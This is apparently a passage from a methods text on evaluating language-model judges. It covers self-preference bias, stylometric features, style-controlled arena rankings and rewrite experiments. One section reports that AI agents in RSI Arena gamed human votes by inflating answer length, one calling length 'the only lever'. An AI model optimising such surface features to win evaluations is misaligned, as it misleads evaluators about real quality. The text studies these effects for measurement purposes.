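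Psychologists have long had methods for groups whose members all judge one another. The social relations model, which Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki (2024), in *Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades*, trace to work by Warner and colleagues in 1979 and by Kenny and La Voie in 1984, separates how generously a person rates others from how well others rate that person. Fitting these two effects by least squares to a complete round robin of n models, without self-grades, gives:

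model effect = (n − 1)² ÷ [n(n − 2)] × (average received − overall average) + (n − 1) ÷ [n(n − 2)] × (average given − overall average)

The last part of the formula raises the effect of a model that is a lenient judge, because the average it received excludes its own lenient scores. With five models, the two weights are 16/15 and 4/15. Gemini received 8.47 on average and gave 8.77, and the overall average without self-grades is 8.08. Its effect is therefore 16/15 × 0.39 + 4/15 × 0.69 = 0.60. GPT-5.2 has 0.48 and Claude 0.47, so Gemini is first again, even with its self-grades excluded.

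Keeping self-grades out also allows a stricter test of self-preference. To test a judge, the analyst uses the other four judges' scores to measure each model's quality, fits a line to the judge's scores for the other four models, and predicts the judge's score for itself from that line. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2's score for itself is 0.79 points above the prediction. The excess is 0.24 for Qwen, 0.17 for Claude, 0.07 for Gemini and 0.06 for Llama. The average is 0.26, about twice the earlier figure of 0.12, so including the self-grades hid some of the excess. Each line is fitted to only four points, and Qwen's extends well beyond the models used to fit it, so only GPT-5.2's excess is large enough to stand out.

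Mignemi and colleagues propose a more complete model for courses in which students grade one another. It allows a student's performance, leniency and reliability as a grader to be correlated. Most rating models assume that how well people grade is unrelated to how well they do the work, which is doubtful when the same students do both. The five language models on MT-Bench fit this idea, because the three with the best answers also separate good answers from bad ones most sharply. If there is such a link, the quality of a model's answers helps to show how reliable its grades are, but five models are far too few to estimate the link.

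### Self-preference at a known level of quality

A 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own text and tended to favour it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, describe the earlier study's main result as a linear correlation between how well a model recognised its own text and how strongly it preferred that text. Later researchers questioned how the field measures self-preference, because a model that often picks its own answers may be biased or may have written better answers.

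Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges on the same pairs of answers:

DBG score = share of wins the judge gives its own answers − share of wins the gold judges give them

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. The gold verdict is the majority choice of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, so it reflects the opinions of other language models rather than verified correct answers.

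In one comparison between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen gave its own answers 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, and the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 and Llama's is +4.5. If the gold verdicts are right, Llama favoured itself and Qwen did not, although comparing only the two models' verdicts makes Qwen seem to favour itself by 2.3 points.

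Chen and colleagues report much higher scores for small models. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. This doesn't necessarily mean that small models are more biased. If the gold judges gave a small model 8% of the wins and the model judged by tossing a coin, it would give itself 50%, and its DBG score would be 42 without any favouritism. Qwen's flat slope on MT-Bench involves the same problem, since a judge that can't tell good answers from bad will overrate weak models, including itself if it is weak.

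The score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the probability that a judge picks its own answer is:

P(own answer) = σ(quality gap + bias)

The function σ, which converts logits into probabilities, flattens near 0 and 1, so the same bias in logits adds fewer percentage points when one model already wins nearly every time. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0% of the wins and the gold judges gave it 92.4%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the figures were 53.8% and 49.0%. DeepSeek's DBG score of 4.8 is therefore eight times QwQ's 0.6. Roughly converting the overall win rates into logits gives biases of 0.19 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for QwQ, a factor of only about two.

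Small DBG scores are hard to tell from noise. The main experiments used 500 questions per dataset, so if a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of them, the DBG score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. In a check on 100 pairs, the gold verdicts matched human choices 74% of the time.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored all the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the twenty models judged pairs containing one of its own answers, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times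 when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with 43.4% for a designated answer by another model, a difference of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite tendency, at 19.3% and 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant preference. Averaging across judges would hide most of these preferences because the two directions largely cancel.

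A difference near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct chose its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs, and chose a designated answer by another model just as rarely. It almost always changed its choice when the order changed, so we can't infer its preferences from this result.

Yang and colleagues' subtraction can't fully remove a judge's general preference for a certain style, although they argue that it removes this too. Either answer in a pair from other models can be the designated one, so the baseline is half the share of such pairs on which the judge is consistent. It corrects for judges that choose by position. If a judge favours bullet points and writes with them, its own answers will still win more often than the baseline, even if it has no tendency to favour its own work as such. The equal-quality labels are also imperfect, as they agreed with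 human groupings on 79.8% of pairs in a set that the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

The prompts in this experiment came from AlpacaEval, and most have no single correct answer. Self-preference may affect grades less when a judge can check answers against a key. In Lin's exam study, where most questions had an official answer, neither model family clearly favoured its own.

### Hiding the author and changing the label

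Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having models select sentences instead of writing stories. They gave ten models the same 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting, and asked them to choose the 20 most useful for a story. Each model made 30 selections. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

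The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, such as originality and coherence, without being told the source of each one. Each judge scored every selection three times. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than they gave the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also gave its selections some of their highest scores. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than the rest.

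To allow for severity and quality, the researchers fitted a model of the kind that `lmer` handles:

`score ~ is_self + (1|judge) + (1|selector) + (1|selection)`

The coefficient of `is_self` measures how much higher judges score their own selections than the judge's severity and the selector's quality predict. It was +0.181 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.23. But two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their scores for each criterion on two neighbouring numbers. Without those two judges, the coefficient fell to +0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

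This equation, like the Rasch model, gives every judge the same slope, so judges that barely separate selections can look as if they favour weak ones, including their own. Leaving out judges after seeing their scores is open to criticism, but the researchers again found no significant self-preference on average when they kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them. The effect varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general tendency among judges to favour their own selections, but individual judges may still favour or mark down their own.

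In a second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored about equally when the author was hidden. They then told the judge who had made each selection, using a label that was false half the time. The label was either "your own selection" or "another language model", and no model was named.

| Average score (1–7) | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
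|---|---|---|
| Actually the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Actually another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference. The researchers had matched the selections to keep the true author's effect small, so finding little effect isn't independent evidence. The label effect is convincing because the same selection received both labels.

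Six of the ten judges scored selections higher than in the first experiment when the label said the selections were their own, and lower when it said they were another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed their scores only for selections labelled as their own, which they scored higher, while GPT-5.5 changed its scores only for those labelled as another model's, which it scored lower. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

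The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 full-length research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a common style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.116 points.

One explanation of self-preference is that judges prefer familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to produce themselves. Chae and colleagues argue that if this were so, a model's own selections should have scored higher even with the author hidden, and they did not. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because every selection drew on the same ready-made sentences, and familiarity may depend more on wording than on the choice of ideas. The label experiment shows more directly that telling a judge who wrote a text can change the score when the text stays the same.

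Evaluators should therefore keep information about authorship out of the judge's prompt. This is harder when a model reviews and improves its own drafts, because the conversation may show who wrote the text. It is unclear whether a recognisable writing style can have the same effect as an explicit label, which Chae and colleagues did not test.

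## Measuring style and estimating its effect on scores

Stylometry is the study of writing style through countable properties of a text, such as sentence length. Scholars have long used it to attribute disputed works to their authors. An analyst can use similar counts to test whether judges give higher scores to longer answers or to answers with more bold type.

### A workable set of features

Most of the features below take a few lines of code to compute. The last three count symbols from Markdown, a plain-text notation that language models use for formatting.

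| Feature | How to compute it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), counted the same way for every answer | Hidden reasoning that the judge never saw |
| Sentence length | Words divided by sentences | Lists without full stops, which look like one long sentence |
| Word variety | Share of different words in each run of 50 words, averaged over all such runs | Names and technical terms |
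| Readability | Coleman–Liau grade: 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8 | Languages other than English |
| Hedging | Expressions such as "perhaps" and "it seems" per 100 words, from a fixed list | Words with a second meaning, such as "may" |
| Headings | Lines that start with one to six hash signs and a space | Comments in program code |
| List items | Lines that start with a dash, an asterisk, a plus sign or a number and a full stop | Dialogue that opens with a dash |
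| Bold | Passages between pairs of double asterisks | Program code that contains double asterisks |

*Who's Your Judge?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list, plus measures of grammatical complexity, to detect whether a person or a language model gave a score. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes code blocks before counting Markdown, which avoids several of the errors in the last column.

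The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) measures word variety over 50-word runs because the ordinary type-token ratio depends on text length. The ordinary ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A 50-word paragraph with 40 different words has a ratio of 0.80. Repeating the paragraph once lowers the ratio to 0.40, although the vocabulary hasn't changed. MATTR stays at 0.80 because every run of 50 words still contains the same 40 different words.

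### How much a text reveals about its author

Language models have recognisable styles. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse the same political statements under the same instructions. Two further models supplied texts for a fifth category, "unknown". Dietrich then trained a small language model to name the author. On 24 statements that were not in its training data, it reached a macro F1 score of 0.978. (This score combines missed and false identifications, averages them over the five categories, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.)

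Models used as judges can sometimes do this too. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached 0.996 on the four named models, while Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.387 with the same examples.

Dietrich's classifier used whole texts, so it could pick up fixed phrases, such as GPT-5.2's frequent "not verifiable as stated", which none of the features in the table would capture. The table's eight counts will probably identify models less well, and a result from political analysis may not hold for other kinds of writing. Analysts can check their own features by training a simple classifier on some tasks and measuring how often it identifies the right model on the rest.

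If the classifier is nearly always right, comparing models can't separate the effect of style from the effect of the model. The analyst would need answers in the same style from different models, and there are almost none. Suppose that every answer with more than five list items comes from Model C and every answer with five or fewer comes from another model. If the long lists score higher, the judge may favor lists or Model C may be better, and collecting more answers with the same pattern wouldn't show which.

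The number of features also matters. A regression of five models' average scores on four features has five coefficients, one for each feature and one for the overall level, so it will normally reproduce the averages exactly, even if the features are random numbers. With five or more features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well, and the between-model effect of any one feature is not identifiable. Data from the five models that graded one another on MT-Bench therefore cannot show which of the eight features in the table explains their average scores, however many answers each model gives.

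### Differences between models and differences within a model

The answers of a single model also differ in style from one another, and here the analyst has much more data. Five models with 80 answers each provide 400 answers but only five averages. The useful regression therefore splits each feature into two parts, the model's average and the answer's deviation from that average:

score = overall mean + model + task + judge + B × (model's average) + (W + judge's own departure) × (answer's deviation) + interactions + remainder

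B, the between-model slope, is how much higher models score when they use more of the feature on average. W, the within-model slope, is how much higher an answer scores when it contains more of the feature than is usual for the model that wrote it. Each judge's departure from W accounts for some judges rewarding the feature more than others.

In the notation of `lmer`, with `x_avg` for the model's average and `x_dev` for the deviation, the regression reads:

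`score ~ x_avg + x_dev + factor(task) + (1|model) + (1 + x_dev|judge) + (1|model:task) + (1|model:judge) + (1|judge:task)`

The term `factor(task)` gives every task its own level, so that W comes from comparing answers to the same task. Without it, a hard task that makes every model write at length would make length look harmful. The term `(1|model:task)` stands for the individual answer if each model wrote one answer per task. It prevents the regression from treating five judges' scores for one answer as scores for five different answers. The term `(1|model)` makes the model a random effect. If every model had a fixed level instead, those levels would absorb all the differences between the models' averages, and B couldn't be estimated even for a single feature.

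Judges' slopes are also hard to compare directly, because a judge that spreads its scores twice as widely as another will have twice the slope for every feature, including those that reflect quality. Dividing each judge's style slope by its discrimination, estimated as in the GPT-5.2 example on MT-Bench, makes the slopes more comparable.

### An invented example

Three models answer three equally hard tasks, and one judge scores the answers. Each cell shows the number of list items followed by the score.

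| Items / score | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 / 5.5 | 2 / 5.0 | 3 / 4.5 | 2 / 5.0 |
| Model B | 5 / 6.5 | 6 / 6.0 | 4 / 7.0 | 5 / 6.5 |
| Model C | 9 / 7.5 | 7 / 8.5 | 8 / 8.0 | 8 / 8.0 |

From one model to the next, the average number of list items rises by three and the average score by 1.5 points, so the between-model slope is +0.5 points per item. The within-model slope is −0.5 points per item. A regression that ignores which model wrote each answer gives a slope of +0.4, because most of the variation in list items is between models.

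These slopes lead to different corrections. Model C leads Model A by 3 points and uses six more items on average. If the analyst removes 0.5 points per item, the lead disappears, and if they remove 0.4, a lead of 0.6 points remains. With the within-model slope, the correction adds 0.5 points per item, and the lead grows to 6 points.

The between-model slope could be positive and the within-model slope negative even if lists had no effect on the judge's scores. Model C's developer may have trained it both to reason better and to use more lists, which would make the between-model slope positive. The models may also use more lists when their answers have little content, which would make the within-model slope negative. The within-model slope avoids the first problem but not the second, so neither slope is necessarily the score a model would gain by adding a list item. Measuring that gain requires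 an experiment that changes the style and keeps the content.

### Style terms for pairwise choices

For pairwise data, the usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each candidate model a strength and predicts the winner from the difference. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × difference in feature 1 + γ₂ × difference in feature 2 + …)

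As before, σ converts logits into probabilities. The strengths are the adjusted ratings, and they estimate how often A would beat B if the two answers had the same style. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, introduced a version with length, headings, list items and bold text in August 2024. According to Huang and colleagues, the site, now called Arena.ai, has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

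Each model's strength accounts for most of any constant difference in style between it and its rivals. The γ coefficients therefore depend mainly on how the winner changes from prompt to prompt as the style gap changes, much like the within-model slope W. The adjusted ranking applies γ to the whole style gap, including the constant part. In the invented example, this step widened Model C's lead from 3 points to 6. Style control thus assumes that a list has the same effect on a model's chance of winning whether the model uses lists habitually or only occasionally.

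In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) applied style control to a language model judge. Their benchmark, Arena-Hard, has 500 prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older model. To test style control, they told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible. Its answers grew from 606 to 834 tokens on average, and its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7, so the advantage from adding detail disappeared.

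Another instruction, to use as much Markdown as possible, suggests that style control can overcorrect. The instruction raised the uncorrected score by only 0.4 points, from 44.5 to 44.9, but with style control the Markdown version scored 6.8 points lower than the ordinary one. The scores alone can't show whether the instruction made the answers worse in other ways, which the formatting had hidden, or style control subtracted more than this judge had added for formatting.

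An earlier correction, made for the AlpacaEval benchmark, adjusted only for length. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each model's answers with a baseline's, and its scores were known to be biased toward long answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included the difference in length, then predicted each model's win rate with that difference set to zero. This length-controlled win rate was a precursor to Arena's method, which also adjusts for formatting and scales length differently.

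### What one unit of a feature means

Readers can interpret a style coefficient only if they know how the analyst scaled the feature. The corrections described here use three scales for length. The table shows the value each scale assigns to three pairs of answers, assuming the difference in length has a standard deviation of 200 tokens.

| Scale | 520 vs 500 tokens | 40 vs 20 tokens | 1,300 vs 500 tokens |
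|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difference, (A − B) ÷ (A + B), as in Arena, Arena-Hard and RSI Arena | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Raw difference ÷ standard deviation, as in the French arena Compar:IA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| Hyperbolic tangent of the raw difference ÷ standard deviation, as in AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Li, Chiang and colleagues chose the relative difference because 20 extra tokens matter more in a very short answer. The hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so beyond a certain gap more length makes no difference. On the raw scale, a few huge gaps can dominate the estimate, so Zilinskas and colleagues cap the most extreme 1% at each end in their fullest model.

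For counts that are often zero, the relative difference can hide how large the gap is. One list item against none gives the maximum value of 1, and so does 20 against none, while 20 against 10 gives only 0.33. The list coefficient therefore mostly reflects whether an answer has a list at all. The studies also measure formatting differently. Huang and colleagues count headings, list items and bold passages, which tend to be more numerous in longer answers, whereas Li, Chiang and colleagues describe their formatting features as densities per token.

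Finally, the analyst divides the relative differences by their standard deviation. A coefficient of γ then means that an increase of one standard deviation in the relative difference multiplies the odds of winning by e^γ. For example, a coefficient of 0.25 raises the odds by 28%. To work out how much one more bold passage changes the odds, a reader would also need the standard deviation, which papers often leave out.

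### What people's votes show

The largest recent estimates come from arenas where people vote, so they measure human preferences rather than those of language model judges. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point, and visitors chose between the models' answers. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further. The table converts the style coefficients from both stages into changes in the odds of winning per standard deviation, with 95% intervals, and does the same for the values Arena published in 2024.

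| Feature | Stage 1 (795 votes) | Stage 2 (1,096 votes) | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +18% (−4% to +45%) | +48% (+27% to +75%) | +28% |
| List items | +34% (+13% to +62%) | +25% (+7% to +44%) | +3% |
| Headings | −1% (−17% to +19%) | +12% (−2% to +29%) | +2% |
| Bold | +25% (+3% to +56%) | −1% (−15% to +18%) | +2% |

The 48% for length in Stage 2 equals about 68 points on the arena's rating scale. Length seems to matter more in Stage 2 than in Stage 1, and bold seems to matter less. However, each change is about 0.23 on the logit scale, and the intervals imply a standard error of about 0.13 for each, so chance could explain either.

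In Stage 1, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but the interval for the length coefficient includes zero. Longer answers also contained more lists and bold, and better models tended to write longer answers, so the regression attributes much of the advantage of long answers to the formatting and model terms.

Without style control, a reference model trained by NVIDIA led the model trained by GPT-6 Astra by 93 points in Stage 2. With style control, it trailed by 7 points, a gap too small to rank one above the other.

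The votes also changed how some agents trained their models. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever". The median answer length of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model gained 305 points relative to the NVIDIA model without style control and 172 points with it. Style control removed 44% of the gain. The remaining 56% may be real improvement, since a 61-token answer often leaves out something useful, or an effect of length that the regression failed to capture.

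The French government's arena, Compar:IA, has far more data. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 of its French-language votes on 116 models. It fitted 13 style features with and without a strength term for each model, the closest available counterpart to the split between B and W. The figures show the change in the odds of winning for each standard deviation increase in a feature.

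| Feature | Ignoring which model wrote the answer | With a strength for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Word variety (MATTR) | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Including the models in the regression removes 59% of the association with bold, 45% of the association with word variety and 89% of the association with sentence length, measured on the logit scale. Models that people prefer tend to write longer sentences, but people show little preference for longer sentences once the regression accounts for the models' strengths. Pooling all the answers would have wrongly suggested a strong preference for long sentences.

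The features also overlap. Headings raised the odds by 22.3% when they were the only style feature in the regression alongside the models' strengths, by 9.1% when it included the other formatting features, and by 6.8% when it also included length and language. The plain type-token ratio falls automatically as a text gets longer, so Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading its coefficient of −26.3% as a preference against varied vocabulary. MATTR had a positive coefficient.

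An average slope can also hide opposite preferences. Across all tasks, code blocks had almost no association with winning (+0.8%), but they raised the odds by 13.1% on programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. These two figures are rough because the researchers sorted the tasks with simple, unvalidated keyword rules. An analyst with enough data can let W differ by type of task as well as by judge.

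Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. These differences could be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that the adjustment reveals the models' true ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

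### Whether judges share the same tastes

The regression for scores gives each judge its own slope, and good evidence supports doing this for language model judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 such judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge chose an overall winner and, in separate calls, chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, humour or factual accuracy. The attribute measurements are therefore the judges' opinions rather than counts, and they cover substance as well as style.

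The researchers then predicted each judge's overall choices from its own attribute verdicts, with one weight per attribute. They left out two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. For each remaining judge, the weights estimated from two halves of the data agreed closely, with reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. Between different judges, the weights correlated at only 0.609 on average. Correcting for noise in the estimates raises that figure to 0.67 at most, so noise explains little of the difference between judges.

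The judges mostly agreed about the attributes. Even when two judges chose different winners, they gave the same verdict on an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons, counting only verdicts that didn't change with the order of the answers. In one case, the judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most, at 64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer. Judges therefore disagree only partly because they weight the attributes differently.

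To check whether the differences in weights came only from different attribute verdicts, Cao and colleagues fitted all the judges' choices to one shared set of verdicts. The correlation between judges' weights was 0.575, about the same as before. Two models from the same family also differed. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

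These weights combine differences between candidate models with differences among each model's own answers, because the equation has no terms for the models that wrote the answers. If a judge favors one developer's models for some other reason, and those models write in an empathetic tone, the judge will appear to favor empathetic answers. Adding a strength term for each candidate model, as the arenas do, would remove much of this effect wherever the data record which model wrote each answer.

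## Testing whether a style effect is irrelevant to quality

A regression can show that longer answers score higher, but not whether they are better. A longer answer may include a step that a shorter one leaves out, in which case the higher score is justified.

### Length in the exam study

In Lin's exam data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score within a typical question was between +0.60 and +0.74, depending on the judge. Taken alone, that correlation is easy to mistake for a strong preference for long answers.

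Across whole answer sheets, length had little apparent effect on scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's three sheets averaged about 230 characters per answer and Claude Sonnet 5's about 520, or 2.3 times as many. If the judges had rewarded length itself, Sonnet's sheets should have scored clearly higher, but they averaged 0.875 of full marks and Luna's 0.868. Scores varied most among Luna's own sheets, from 0.790 to 0.934, though these were all about equally long. At high reasoning effort, Luna's answers outscored Sonnet's by 0.055 with fewer than half the characters.

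Lin's explanation is that, among answers to the same question, the one that covers more of the rubric is usually longer, so length is a proxy for completeness. But between the two families, the extra length mostly reflects a wordier style. Lin treats this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups weakens or reverses a relationship found within each one.

Two model families are not enough to rule out a preference for length, though. If Luna's answers had slightly better content and the judges slightly favored longer answers, the two effects could cancel and produce the same averages. The median correlation also gives narrow and wide wins equal weight, so Sonnet could have ranked slightly higher on most questions and lost heavily on a few.

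### What a length correction takes away

Suppose a rubric gives one point for each correct argument, and an argument takes about 50 words. Model A makes four correct arguments in 200 words and scores 4. Model B makes six in 300 words and scores 6. The judge counts the arguments correctly and ignores length, but a regression of score on length still gives a slope of 0.02 points per word. Correcting for Model B's extra 100 words removes its entire two-point lead, even though that lead came from making two more correct arguments.

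Now suppose that both models make four arguments, but Model B adds 100 words of padding and the judge wrongly gives it two points for the padding. The lengths and scores are the same as before, so the correction is also the same, but this time it is right. Lengths and scores alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Correcting for style can be over-control, which means adjusting for a variable that carries part of the effect of interest. Most real data probably mix points that reflect quality with points that don't, and the correction removes some of each. Adding a measure of completeness to the regression helps only if style doesn't affect that measure, but a judge that counts arguments may find more of them in a longer text.

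Predicting verdicts from style has the same weakness. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had open-weight models of that time judge pairs of solutions to mathematics problems with known answers. Simple classifiers given only word frequencies or part-of-speech sequences predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts. When the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

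Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models mislead the judges by writing more convincingly. But stronger models are also right more often, so style would partly predict the verdicts of even a judge that checked every step. The judge itself may also get a problem wrong when only the weaker model solved it.

### Rewriting the same content

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the style and keeping the content:

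1. Choose answers from every candidate model, covering all the tasks and the full range of scores.
2. Have a language model that is neither a judge nor a candidate rewrite each answer in each style of interest, and also paraphrase it without changing its style.
3. Ask people who don't know the scores whether each rewrite still has the same content, and drop those that don't.
4. Have every judge grade every version in a separate call, so that no judge sees two versions side by side.
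5. Compare each restyled version with the paraphrase of the same answer.

The paraphrase is there because rewriting can change a score even when the style stays the same, for instance by correcting mistakes.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, ran a similar experiment with 600 research ideas from conference papers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ideas in several versions, including a paraphrase, a plain version and embellished versions, such as wordier or overconfident ones. Other versions changed the content by removing support for the idea, adding a logical flaw or adding substance. Six judges, including a later DeepSeek model, scored the ideas on five qualities, such as novelty and clarity.

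Two annotators checked 240 rewrites that were meant to change only the wording. They judged the scientific substance unchanged in 92.5% of them and the quality unchanged in 89.7%. For the most heavily embellished version, they judged the quality unchanged in only 82.5% of cases, so some of its change in score may reflect a real difference in quality.

The study's main measure of style bias, the average absolute difference between the scores of a restyled version and the paraphrase, was 0.566 across the four general-purpose judges. Absolute differences hide the direction of the effect and count noise as a style effect. If a judge's repeated scores for the same text had a standard deviation of 0.5, two gradings would differ by 0.56 on average without any style effect. Averaging signed differences avoids this problem, and grading the paraphrase twice would show how much of the 0.566 is noise.

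The versions with changed content turned out to be essential. In the table, the first four judges received only the idea, while OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, also received abstracts from the same field.

| Judge | Average change with style | Scored the stronger content higher | Scored a plain strong idea above an embellished weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
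| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.078 | 0% | 0% |

OpenReviewer looks almost free of style bias, but it never scored the better idea higher. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse, where a judge gives every text nearly the same score and so can't react to style or to anything else. Style changed Qwen3.5-27B's scores less than half as much as it changed the smaller Qwen model's, but Qwen3.5-27B also missed about half of the real differences in content.

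### Cancelling the rewriter's other changes

A rewriter told to change one feature usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *RATE* by rewriting every text twice. They developed the method for reward models, but it works for any judge that gives scores.

Suppose a prose answer with several typos scores 6.0. A rewriter turns it into bullet points and also corrects the typos, and the new version scores 7.5. The difference of 1.5 combines the effects of the bullets and of the corrected typos. The rewriter then turns the bulleted version back into prose, the typos stay corrected, and the result scores 6.5. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.0, the effect of the bullets alone:

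effect of bullets = score of the bulleted rewrite − score of the same rewrite turned back into prose

If an answer starts with bullets, the rewriter first removes them and then puts them back. Reber and colleagues prove that the average score difference between the two rewrites is unbiased if two conditions hold. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the style feature, and they must add the same amount to the score whatever the style. The first condition could fail for lists, because turning a list into prose may require linking words such as "because", which add reasoning that the list left out.

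The effect of removing a feature from answers that have it can also differ from the effect of adding it to answers that don't. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would keep its lead without its bullet points needs to measure the effect of removing them.

### Style as a facet

Once every judge has graded every version, style is a facet like prompt wording. With `answer` standing for the original answer behind a set of versions, the core of the model is:

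`score ~ version + (1|answer) + (1|judge) + (1|answer:judge) + (1|version:judge) + (1|version:task) + (1|version:answer)`

The coefficients of `version` give each style's effect averaged over judges and tasks. An ordinary decomposition leaves this effect inside the model effect. The term `(1|version:judge)` measures how much a style's effect varies between judges, and `(1|version:task)` measures how much it varies between tasks. The last term covers answers whose scores rise or fall unusually far after a rewrite, including those whose content the rewrite damaged.

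An evaluator can also rewrite each model's answers in the other model's style. Take the invented table from the start, and suppose again that only Model A uses bullet points and that both judges add a point for them. The crossed experiment would then give these averages:

| | With bullet points | In prose |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's content | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Model B's content | 6.5 | 5.5 |

Model A leads by 0.5 in either style, and bullets add 1.0 to either model's content, which together make up the original lead of 1.5. Ji and colleagues' experiment is similar to this design, but it crosses style with the strength of the content rather than with the model that wrote it.

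### Markdown, padding and truncation

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges with pairwise choices between April and June 2025. For 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once in Markdown and once in plain prose, and the judges compared the two in both orders. In the table, a score of +1 means a judge always chose Markdown, and −1 means it always chose prose. The padding column uses the same scale for longer and shorter texts.

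| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, mathematics | Markdown, creative writing | Padding | Chose complete over truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 | 96% |

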